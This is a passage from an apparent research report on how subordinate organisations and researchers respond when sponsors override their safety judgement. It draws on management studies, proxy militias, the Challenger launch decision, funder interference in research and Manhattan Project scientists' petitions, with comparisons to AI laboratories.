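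This benefits the sponsor, but not necessarily the public. A parent company could meet all five criteria and still order something dangerous, and its laboratory would then probably carry out the order with more energy. But a sponsor that knows the work and allows challenges is more likely to discover that it is wrong. Fair process therefore makes a laboratory safer only if objections sometimes change the decision; otherwise, it mainly helps people accept being overruled.

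The unwelcome decisions in these studies hurt the subsidiary itself, through a smaller budget or a product that sold badly in its market. A manager can accept such a loss for the good of the company. A researcher who expects a system to harm strangers has less reason to be consoled by a fair hearing, because the strangers had no say. We can't tell from Kim and Mauborgne's results how much this weakens the effect of a fair hearing.

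### Rules that people follow when nobody is watching

Steven Blader and Tom Tyler compared legitimacy with the threat of punishment more directly, in two studies they describe in an article for NYU Stern. In the first, 540 employees of a division of a multinational bank reported in a confidential questionnaire how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they did so when no one would know, and how often they neglected the rules. They also reported how closely supervisors watched them, how much it would hurt to be caught, whether they regarded the authorities as legitimate, and whether the company's values matched their own.

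At the bank, legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than surveillance and sanctions did. The second study covered employees of many companies across the United States. Legitimacy and shared values again better predicted whether employees followed rules when no one was watching and whether they avoided breaking them. But surveillance and sanctions better predicted ordinary compliance, a result Blader and Tyler had not expected.

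The incentive model can explain this. When nobody is watching, *p* is close to zero, and people comply only if *L* is greater than *c*. Ordinary compliance also includes many occasions when the boss is watching. A sponsor's threats should therefore have more effect on launch dates, which the sponsor can easily see, than on how hard a team looks for faults.

The comparison may exaggerate the importance of legitimacy. One of the statements used to measure it was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and people who agree with that are almost certain to report that they follow rules. Tyler also cites an estimate that incentives at work explain about ten per cent of the variation in employees' behaviour. This may understate the effect of penalties, because employees of the same firm often face similar ones, and a penalty that hardly varies can't explain much variation in behaviour,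 however strong its effect. The threat of losing most of a laboratory's computing power is also much more serious than the threat of a reprimand.

Tyler's theory is also difficult to apply to safety disputes. Tyler assumes that a company's leaders want their staff to follow proper rules, and explicitly sets aside leaders who create an unethical climate for their own profit. In his theory, legitimacy and shared moral values both encourage obedience. For a researcher who receives a dangerous directive, the two may conflict, because the owner is entitled to decide but has decided wrongly. The two studies did not examine which has more influence when this happens.

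### Adopting a practice on paper

Subsidiaries have to satisfy both their parent company and the laws, customs and professional opinion of the country where they work. Kostova and Roth (2002) call this "institutional duality" in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*. They studied how subsidiaries adopted a quality-management practice that the parent required, using data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 locations in ten countries.

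Kostova and Roth distinguished implementation, where a subsidiary's staff do what a practice requires, from internalisation, where they believe in its value. In ceremonial compliance, the subsidiary implements the practice without believing in it. Their model explains how a subsidiary adopts a practice by conditions in the host country and by the subsidiary's relationship with its parent, including how far it depends on, trusts and identifies with the parent. The data generally supported the model. A subsidiary has a reason to look obedient if it depends on its parent, and a reason to think the practice worthwhile if it trusts and identifies with the parent.

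*Practice Implementation within a Multidivisional Firm* applies similar reasoning to corporate social responsibility, which is closer to safety than quality management is. It proposes that a sub-unit will implement such practices more fully when headquarters presses harder, when other sub-units have already adopted them, and when the sub-unit itself considers them legitimate. The first claim seems to conflict with the worked example above, in which pressure led to pretence, but both can be right if the effect of pressure depends on what headquarters can see. Pressure should lead to real implementation when headquarters can see what the sub-unit actually does, but may only improve the sub-unit's reports when headquarters sees nothing else.

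Compliance in form only can make a laboratory safer or more dangerous. Researchers told to cut back on testing might keep doing it under another name. Managers told to carry out a safety review might hold the meeting, file the form and launch on the date they had already chosen. A regulator would have trouble spotting either from the documents. If the review was once genuine and deadlines gradually tightened, even the reviewers might not notice that it had become a formality.

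### How resentment builds

Organisational psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for a person's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other, whether or not the employer has written any of it down. A company that recruits researchers by saying that safety comes first may create such a contract without intending to. The idea can also be extended to an organisation's leaders, such as DeepMind's founders, who expected more independence than Google gave them.

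A psychological contract breach occurs when an employee concludes that the employer has failed to keep a promise. QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach* (2020), a research summary for American child-welfare agencies, distinguishes this judgement from violation, the emotional state that can result. An employee may notice a broken promise but accept that circumstances changed, and become resentful only if they feel wronged.

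*The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) pooled earlier studies to test a model of how breach affects behaviour. In this model, breach leads to feelings of violation and mistrust, these feelings damage attitudes such as job satisfaction and commitment, and the attitudes affect what people do.

| Outcome | Association with breach |
|---|---|
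| Violation and mistrust of management | Strong |
| Lower job satisfaction | Strong |
| Lower commitment to the organisation | Moderate |
| Intention to leave | Moderate |
| Worse performance and less voluntary help to others | Modest |
| Actually leaving | None found |

Breaches of what psychologists call relational promises, such as meaningful work or personal support, correlated more strongly with the intention to leave than breaches over pay did. A promise to let researchers put safety first is presumably relational, so if a laboratory breaks that promise, a large pay rise may not repair the damage.

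The gap between intending to leave and leaving recalls the Amsterdam experiment, but it may depend more on the job market than on courage. In a later meta-analysis of 134 studies, de Jong and co-authors (2020) found that a country's unemployment and inflation rates affected how closely breach was associated with performance and turnover. AI researchers have had more outside offers than most employees, so a breach might lead more of them to leave, although those who would forfeit shares by leaving have a reason to stay.

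Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Unhappy or suspicious people may be quicker to see broken promises, so some of the mistrust may have come before the breach. But if the causal account is even partly right, a broken promise lowers *L* for every later directive, including sensible ones, and the people who stay may shift from willing compliance towards ceremonial compliance.

### Armed groups and the states that back them

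Governments that sponsor rebel groups abroad find them especially hard to control, because a government cannot sue a militia or dismiss its members. The groups accept sponsorship because they need money, weapons and training, although Byman points out in *Why be a pawn to a state?* that it often has serious disadvantages for them.

Two Kashmiri militant groups responded differently to the same directive from Pakistan. In December 2001 members of Jaish-e-Mohammad, a group Pakistan had backed since the late 1990s, attacked the Indian parliament. According to *Fragile Proxies* (Popovic, 2014), Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, had not known of the plan and was outraged. Under pressure from India and the United States, he banned the main militant groups, then let them reorganise under new names if they kept a lower profile. Lashkar-e-Taiba complied, but two years after the attack, plotters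 from Jaish-e-Mohammad and another group twice tried to assassinate Musharraf.

Popovic explains compliance by how a group is organised. A sponsor deals with the group's leaders, who must control their commanders, who must control the fighters. In a centralised group, the leaders can cut off supplies to anyone who disobeys. In a decentralised one, commanders have local sources of support and can modify orders. In a factionalised one, rival leaders may ignore the central leadership altogether. Trouble often starts when the sponsor changes its policy, for instance by accepting peace talks, and the leaders cannot make their followers accept the change.

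To test this, Popovic assembled data on 188 pairings of a state and a rebel group between 1968 and 2012, of which 81 involved at least one defection. He counts as defection anything a group does for its own benefit at the sponsor's expense, from ignoring orders to attacking the sponsor, which is a broader definition than this report uses. With other features held at typical values, the predicted chance of defection in a given year was 5% for a centralised group, 9% for a decentralised one and 21% for a factionalised one. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one defection over five years would be about 23%, 38% and 69%.

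Popovic also found, surprisingly, that groups sharing an ethnic identity with their sponsor had about two and a half times the odds of defecting. He suggests that popular sympathy in the sponsor's country made these groups confident that support would continue whatever they did. Neither shared ideology nor having several state sponsors made a reliable difference. When the sponsor had trained a group's fighters, the group's odds of defecting were roughly 40% lower.

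Group structure still mattered when Popovic reran the analysis without groups that had fragmented in the year they defected. This suggests that factionalised groups don't defect more merely because splitting into factions is itself a kind of defection. The published article (Popovic 2017) reaches the same conclusion. But the data can't rule out that quarrels over the sponsor's demands made some groups less centralised in the first place.

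AI laboratories have a similar chain of delegation, in which research teams with their own reputations and outside offers resemble commanders with local sources of support. A change in the sponsor's policy is also a likely cause of conflict in both settings. *Unruly Proxies* examines why some governments continue to support groups that have turned on them, and a company that depends on a laboratory's models could also keep funding the laboratory after a similar break.

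The comparison between rebel commanders and researchers does not hold for motives or methods. Rebel commanders who defect are often protecting territory, income or their lives, while a researcher who refuses on safety grounds may be giving up income to protect other people. Researchers can also resign legally, and their employers can respond through contracts and the courts. Popovic's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often laboratories will defy their sponsors.

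Even the finding about centralisation needs care when applied to a laboratory. A chief executive with firm control over staff and computers can deliver the compliance the sponsor has paid for, and individual teams will find it hard to refuse. The same executive could also make the whole laboratory refuse. In a loosely run laboratory, refusals should be more common but smaller, and the sponsor may be able to give the work to another team.

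## How does a safety objection get withdrawn, or never voiced?

An organisation can also refuse its sponsor and then change its mind within hours. Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, did this on 27 January 1986. Its engineers advised NASA, its customer, not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning because the weather would be too cold. By midnight Thiokol had recommended the launch in writing. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

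The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the managers and several of the engineers within weeks of the accident. Few disputes between a sponsor and its subordinates have left such a full record. But that record is largely what people remembered after a disaster, when many of them had reason to defend themselves.

### The engineers' data

Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. When the rocket ignited, gas pressure pushed the first ring across its groove and into the gap. The pressure also bent the joint open, so the ring had only a fraction of a second to seal it. If hot gas got past the first ring, the second might no longer be touching the metal. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, said that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a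 sponge.

In June 1985, Thiokol had tested the second ring at different temperatures. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, gives the results. At 100°F (38°C), the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The forecast for the launch was 29°F (−2°C).

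On the evening before the launch, the engineers relied mainly on the record of earlier flights. The coldest launch, at 53°F in January 1985, had let the most soot past the first ring, so they advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. Someone on the call objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been less soot on that flight and that it was paler. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

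With only those two flights to compare, temperature did not seem to matter much. Nobody had plotted all 24 earlier flights by temperature, though *Power to Explore* gives the figures:

| Temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring problems in these joints | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If the seven flights with problems were a random selection from the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be C(7,4)/C(24,4) = 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone who picks 63°F as the cutoff already knows which flights had problems. It also can't show how much worse the rings would do at 29°F, but it is a much better argument than the one the engineers made.

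The Thiokol engineers had little time to find a better argument against launching. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) explains that they set their own deadline, because cancelling before ground crews began fuelling at 12:30 a.m. would spare NASA the cost of draining the tank. They divided the charts among themselves and never looked them over together. Some of the charts came from earlier presentations in which Thiokol had used the same data to recommend flying.

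### From no to yes in one evening

NASA was the first to ask about the cold. Early in the afternoon, a manager at Marshall, the NASA centre in Alabama responsible for the boosters, asked whether the forecast worried Thiokol. The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Thiokol in Utah with Marshall and the launch site in Florida.

After the engineers presented their charts, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, his usual contact at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice.

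Mulloy replied that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning NASA and Thiokol had relied on for years of flights. He also objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and is widely quoted as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that his point was practical, because a 53°F limit might have grounded the shuttle until spring. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning. He added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating that advice.

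Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to talk privately, but the discussion lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he realised he was not getting through. The other eight or so engineers said nothing.

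Mason then told Lund, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." They and two other managers, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

At 11 p.m. Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA. He said that the cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive. He also said that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal the joint if the first did not. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

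The people in Alabama and Florida therefore did not know that engineers in Utah still objected, and the engineers did not know what people at the other two sites expected. Vaughan found that during the private discussion those people had expected a cancellation, and that the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept objecting. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly in conditions the motor was not qualified for. According to Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016), he refused to sign the launch recommendation. Kilminster signed it and faxed it from Utah. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster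 normally signed such documents.

The objection then went no further up NASA's chain of command. Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and discussed the weather and the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, because they thought the matter was settled. Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was certain he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

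### Who had to prove what

Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he did not notice the change until several days later.

One rule is to launch only if the evidence shows that the chance of the cold making a joint fail is below the highest that NASA would accept. Another is to launch unless the evidence shows that the chance is above that limit. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is too poor to show whether the risk is above or below the limit. For example, if NASA would accept a risk of 1 in 100 and the data were compatible with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, NASA would keep the shuttle on the ground under the first rule and launch it under the second, even if everyone agreed on the measurements. A laboratory faces the same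 choice when its tests of a new AI model can't show whether the model is dangerous.

Thiokol's engineers thought they had to prove that the seal would fail, which they could not have done. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, suggested to Boisjoly that he could never have found such proof, because some of the seals did not fail even on the fatal flight. Boisjoly agreed. He had claimed that the cold made failure more likely, and the managers treated his inability to prove more than that as a lack of evidence.

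Mulloy denied that Marshall had reversed the burden of proof, and a colleague, Frank Adams, said he had sat through the same sort of questioning thousands of times. But *Power to Explore* describes a note in which William Riehl, a Marshall engineer on the call, asked at the time whether anyone had ever expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol didn't. Marshall's representative in Florida was also surprised, because the centre was usually more cautious than its contractor. Riehl's note deserves more weight than the later testimony because he wrote it before he knew what would happen.

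### A customer's pressure or a habit of accepting damage?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to please NASA. Its contract was coming up for renewal, and in December 1985 NASA had published rules under which rival companies could bid to become a second supplier of the boosters. *Power to Explore* remarks that the Commission overlooked this threat to Thiokol's monopoly. The existing contract offered up to 14% of its value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for safety. But losing a shuttle would bring a large penalty, so even a purely selfish manager who understood the danger would not have wanted to launch.

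The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct when she began her research. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the original documents in the National Archives changed her mind. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the launch was a mistake that resulted from what she calls the normalisation of deviance. In this process, people find evidence that a design is not behaving as predicted, analyse it and decide that the deviation is acceptable. They then come to expect the deviation, and judge the next one against it.

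With the O-rings, the process took years. The engineers had expected no damage, but when they found some, they concluded that the second ring would provide a backup. They kept this view even though NASA had reclassified the joint in December 1982 as having no backup. By mid-1985 every flight had some erosion. Marshall then imposed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. A review on 15 January 1986 listed no anomalies for the previous mission, although it had had erosion and leaking gas. On 23 January a Marshall report marked the O-ring problem as closed because Thiokol had a plan to fix it.

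Each safe return made the next launch easier to justify. The night before the launch, Mulloy reminded Thiokol that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints. But 24 successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of completing all 24 safely.

Some of the evidence favours Vaughan. The engineers who protested on 27 January had recommended earlier launches with damaged rings, so NASA's managers did not have a history of overriding them. Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that managers were determined to fly regardless of the risk. Vaughan adds that if they had thought the morning too dangerous, they could have launched in the afternoon, when 40 to 50°F was forecast. This argument is weaker,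 since those temperatures were still below Thiokol's limit.

She also disputes that the engineers were united. She found that some favoured launching, but the Commission called only those who had been opposed. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of the launch. Both statements can be true, because most of the engineers said nothing during the private discussion. Some may have agreed with the managers, and others may have thought Boisjoly and Thompson were already making their case.

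Vaughan's theory is less convincing about the reversal itself. The four Thiokol managers had the same history of accepting damage when their company advised against the launch at 9 p.m. as when they recommended it at 11 p.m. In between, they had heard their customer's reaction. Mason said another influence was a set of tests in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed, and that these tests had not come across clearly earlier in the evening. But the results were old and did not show how a cold ring would behave.

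It is harder to say how the customer's reaction changed the managers' minds. In the testimony that the Commission quotes on the reversal, no manager mentions the contract, though it may still have influenced them. Mason claimed that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Lund said that Hardy's dismay made him wonder what he had missed. Lund's account sounds less like fear for the company's income than like the reasoning of the nurses in Hofling's experiment, who supposed that a doctor must know what he was doing. A company that depends on its customer may find such deference easy because it also serves its interests.

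The Commission's account therefore explains Thiokol's reversal better, and Vaughan's explains why Marshall was so hard to convince. Vaughan accepts that pressure to keep to the schedule mattered, and thinks it affected everyone, including the engineers who hurried to finish their charts before the fuelling began.

### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in a July 1985 memo that the joints could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". After he testified about the launch, Thiokol cut him off from space work, and managers and colleagues shunned him, according to a New York Times obituary quoted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*. He had headaches, double vision and depression. UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger* reports that he took medical leave for post-traumatic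 stress disorder and soon resigned. He went on to start a forensic engineering business and gave more than 300 lectures on organisations and ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science awarded him a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility.

Thiokol demoted McDonald to what he called a "non-job job". The Online Archive of California's description of his papers says that this was for his testimony, and that Congress got his job back for him. He then worked on redesigning the boosters. Berkes's *Remembering Allan McDonald* credits him with trying to stop the launch and exposing an apparent cover-up.

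Both men had argued openly with their managers before the launch, and accounts describe them being punished only after they told outsiders what had happened. Their cases suggest that an employer may tolerate internal objections but still punish employees who speak to outsiders, and the men's colleagues at Thiokol could have drawn the same conclusion. Two cases can't establish how often companies retaliate.

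### Objections that nobody heard

Some engineers at Marshall were also worried about the cold, but they did not say so on the teleconference. Ben Powers, who worked on the motors, told his boss, John McCarty, and another senior engineer that he fully supported Thiokol and that it was too cold to launch. McCarty did not pass this on to Hardy. He said later that he had not really decided whether the concern was valid, and that Powers had been free to raise it himself. Powers explained that "you don't override your chain of command" and thought McCarty was entitled to drop the matter without giving a reason. On the morning of the launch, Powers told a colleague that the crew had no better than a fifty-fifty chance.

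Hardy seems to have wanted to hear such objections. He asked his senior advisers not to let him "make a dumb mistake", but he did not poll the other engineers. Keith Coates, a former chief engineer for the motor, had raised his concerns with project officials before the call but did not press them because he no longer had formal responsibility. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project, said people at Marshall could speak freely if they could "stand the heat", though he admitted they might go quiet once the boss had spoken.

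In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" for what happens when employees widely withhold their concerns. They argued that it often begins with managers who dislike negative feedback and assume that managers know best, that employees are mainly self-interested, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions, create few channels for criticism and react badly to the criticism they get. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. Managers then hear few complaints and conclude that little is wrong. Morrison and Milliken based this theory on earlier research and did not test it themselves.

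Three years later Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about times they had kept quiet. Thirty-four (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. About 30% feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and slightly fewer worried about damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and just over a fifth feared retaliation. The categories overlapped, and 40 interviews can't show how common each reason is among employees in general, but they do show that people often keep quiet to avoid losing their colleagues' goodwill, which no employment law can guarantee.

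James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the unspoken rules behind such choices. They began with interviews of nearly 200 employees at a large technology company and followed them with surveys of other working adults. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) they described five beliefs that people tend to take for granted:

- The boss helped to create the present way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
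- One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for one's career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported keeping quiet more often, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for differences between bosses and workplaces. The beliefs may come from school, family or an earlier job, so a new manager who sincerely invites criticism may still hear little. However, the surveys relied on people's reports of their own silence, and someone who has kept quiet for other reasons may adopt the beliefs as an excuse.

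Some of these rules closely fit that evening, although Detert and Edmondson were not studying Challenger. Powers would not go over his boss's head. Boisjoly could not supply the solid data that Marshall expected. When Reinartz asked for dissent, any Thiokol engineer who voiced it would have contradicted his own managers in front of the company's most important customer.

### Fear and futility

Fear of punishment and a belief that speaking is futile both produce silence, but they respond to different remedies. In a simple model, a person objects when

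*qB* > *rC* + *e*

Here *q* is the chance that the objection changes the decision and *B* is how much the person values that change. The chance of punishment is *r*, the harm it would do to the person is *C*, and *e* is the effort and awkwardness of objecting even when nobody retaliates.

Suppose *B* is 100, *C* is 200, *r* is 0.1 and *e* is 5. The expected loss from speaking is 25, so a researcher speaks only if the chance of success is above 25%. If the employer could credibly promise never to punish objections, the expected loss would fall to 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough. But a researcher who puts the chance at 2% would still say nothing unless managers showed that objections sometimes change decisions.

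Boisjoly's testimony suggests that he and Thompson stopped objecting more because it seemed futile than because they were afraid. They had already opposed the launch in front of four managers, and he said they stopped because nobody was listening. Yet his estimate of *q* was probably too low. Hardy had promised not to overrule Thiokol, and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, later said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. One sentence in reply to Reinartz's question might have been enough, although Lucas made his claim after the disaster, when it was easy to be sure he would have listened.

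Neither motive fully explains Powers, or Boisjoly's remark that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing the engineers. Both men seem to have regarded the hierarchy as legitimate and thought they had done their duty once they had told their superiors. An organisation where nobody feared punishment could still lose objections this way, because each person assumes that someone more senior will pass the warning on.

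### When a funder dislikes the findings

Sponsors can also press researchers to change or withhold their findings. In August 1985, when Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from the conclusions. According to *Power to Explore*, the sentence warned that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Mulloy maintained that Thiokol had never presented temperature as the most important concern.

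McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, tried to measure how often funders interfere in public health research. They identified 208 trials, published between 2007 and 2016, that tested programmes to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They asked one author from each trial about seven kinds of interference, such as delaying publication until after an election, asking for different conclusions or trying to discredit members of the team. Of the 104 who responded, 98 answered these questions, and 18 of those (18%) reported at least one kind of interference. Nine reported the most common kind, a funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published.

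The true figure is very uncertain because half the authors did not respond. It would be 9% if none of them had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low because they sampled only published trials, which left out any that a funder had suppressed completely. Some researchers may also have been afraid to answer honestly. But researchers with a grievance may have been more eager to take part, which would raise the figure.

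Other surveys that they cite produced broadly similar figures, although the questions and periods differed:

| Who answered | Period | Share reporting interference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of health trials | One trial | 18% |
| Australian public health researchers | 5.5 years | 21% |
| Canadian government scientists | 5 years | 24% had been asked to leave findings out of a report |
| Australian ecologists in government, industry and universities | Not given | 34%, 30% and 5% |

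In the health trials, interference was more common when the funder was a government department with duties besides research (28%) than when it was a dedicated research agency (19%). The numbers were so small that the difference could easily be chance, though it is what one would expect if departments have policies to defend. No author with industry funding reported interference, but the sample had too few industry-funded trials to compare companies with other funders.

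These surveys count attempts by funders and mostly do not record whether the researchers gave in. All the health trials were published, so at least some of the pressure must have failed or only delayed publication. Even a delay can keep research out of a policy decision. McCrabb and colleagues cite a report by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, who found that the Department of Health had deliberately held back publication of key research, so Parliament made an important decision about minimum alcohol prices without seeing it.

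## What did weapons scientists do when a government overrode their judgement?

NASA could take its business away from Thiokol, but it could not imprison the engineers. A government that sponsors weapons research can use secrecy laws and the police, and it often owns the only laboratories where the work is possible. Four cases are documented well enough to compare: the Chicago scientists on the American atomic bomb project, the physicist Joseph Rotblat's departure from that project, Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme in Iraq, and Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons organisation.

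### The Chicago scientists and the atomic bomb

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Several leading scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, at the University of Chicago, were refugees from Europe who had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten and the Chicago laboratory had solved its main problems. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) contrasts this with Los Alamos, where staff were racing to assemble the weapons. Richard Feynman, who worked there, said late in life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

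The Army told the Chicago scientists to discuss such matters only in twos and threes. They held seminars anyway, but the younger ones did not know at first that their seniors were asking the same questions. The scientists may also not have known how far the decision had gone. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, agreed that the bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, reported this to his staff. Byers, however, thinks he told them that the committee existed but not what it would advise. If she is right, the scientists spent June debating a question they wrongly believed was open.

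Seven of the scientists, led by the chemist and physicist James Franck, sent Stimson a report dated 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

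Compton forwarded the Franck committee's report and argued in a covering note that delay would prolong the war and lead to more deaths. Stimson's office then asked for the opinion of a four-man scientific panel that included Compton. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But the Franck committee had wanted a demonstration mainly to make arms control possible after the war. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that the panel changed the audience from the Allies to the Japanese government, and so judged the idea by whether it would end the war.

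The panel may still have been right that a demonstration would not have ended the war. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which few officials would have seen and which would have left no lasting trace. They think an explosion over a forest near Tokyo might have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities, though they accept that nobody can know.

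### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had done as much as anyone to start the project. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons. In 1945 he tried to meet Roosevelt, but the president died first. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, met Szilard but was unsympathetic. In July Szilard tried a petition instead.

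In a recollection quoted in Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard said he knew by the time of the petition that he could not dissuade the government, but wanted scientists to go on record against bombing cities. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that American scientists would have less excuse for staying silent.

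Leo Szilard first petitioned the president not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". That version gained 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the note attached to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). He softened it to widen support, and he and 69 colleagues signed the final version of 17 July. In it, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), they asked that the bomb not be used unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

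*Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) shows that these scientists disputed how the bomb should be used more than whether it could ever be used. Later writers have often wrongly described them as opposed to any use. The Franck Report allowed for an attack on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. The final petition allowed one if Japan refused to surrender after detailed terms had been published. Kirstein goes too far when he says that Szilard's position hardly differed from the government's, since the government never published such terms.

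At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, another of the project's sites, Gest found 67 signatures on Szilard's petition, including his own. Another 18 scientists there signed a version that asked for an explicit warning about a new weapon. Two colleagues wrote a counter-petition in which they called Szilard's effort a threat to security and claimed to speak for people with children at the front. The military stopped the petition from circulating further, arguing that it revealed that a usable bomb existed.

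No one at Los Alamos signed the petition. Edward Teller had meant to circulate it there, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having given in. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but thought the military had made its decision long before. As a result, the Army faced no collective protest from Los Alamos, whose labour it still needed, and the laboratory that did protest had little work left to withhold.

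Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, so he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until 1 August. Stimson's assistant then put it in a secret file, and President Truman never saw it. Sources disagree about whether Stimson had returned from Europe by then. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

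Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the president. In a letter that Gest quotes, he wrote that this would help to "control the individual activities" of scientists with political ideas and confine them to proper channels. An official channel can therefore serve a sponsor even when the officials who receive the scientists' views don't intend to consider them. The Interim Committee's secretary also dismissed the petition, arguing that the scientific panel already represented the scientists.

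Truman might not have changed his mind if he had read it. Ralph Bard, under-secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from its advice to give no warning. He resigned and then told Truman in person that a full invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. Truman replied that he had considered the matter carefully.

### What the poll measured

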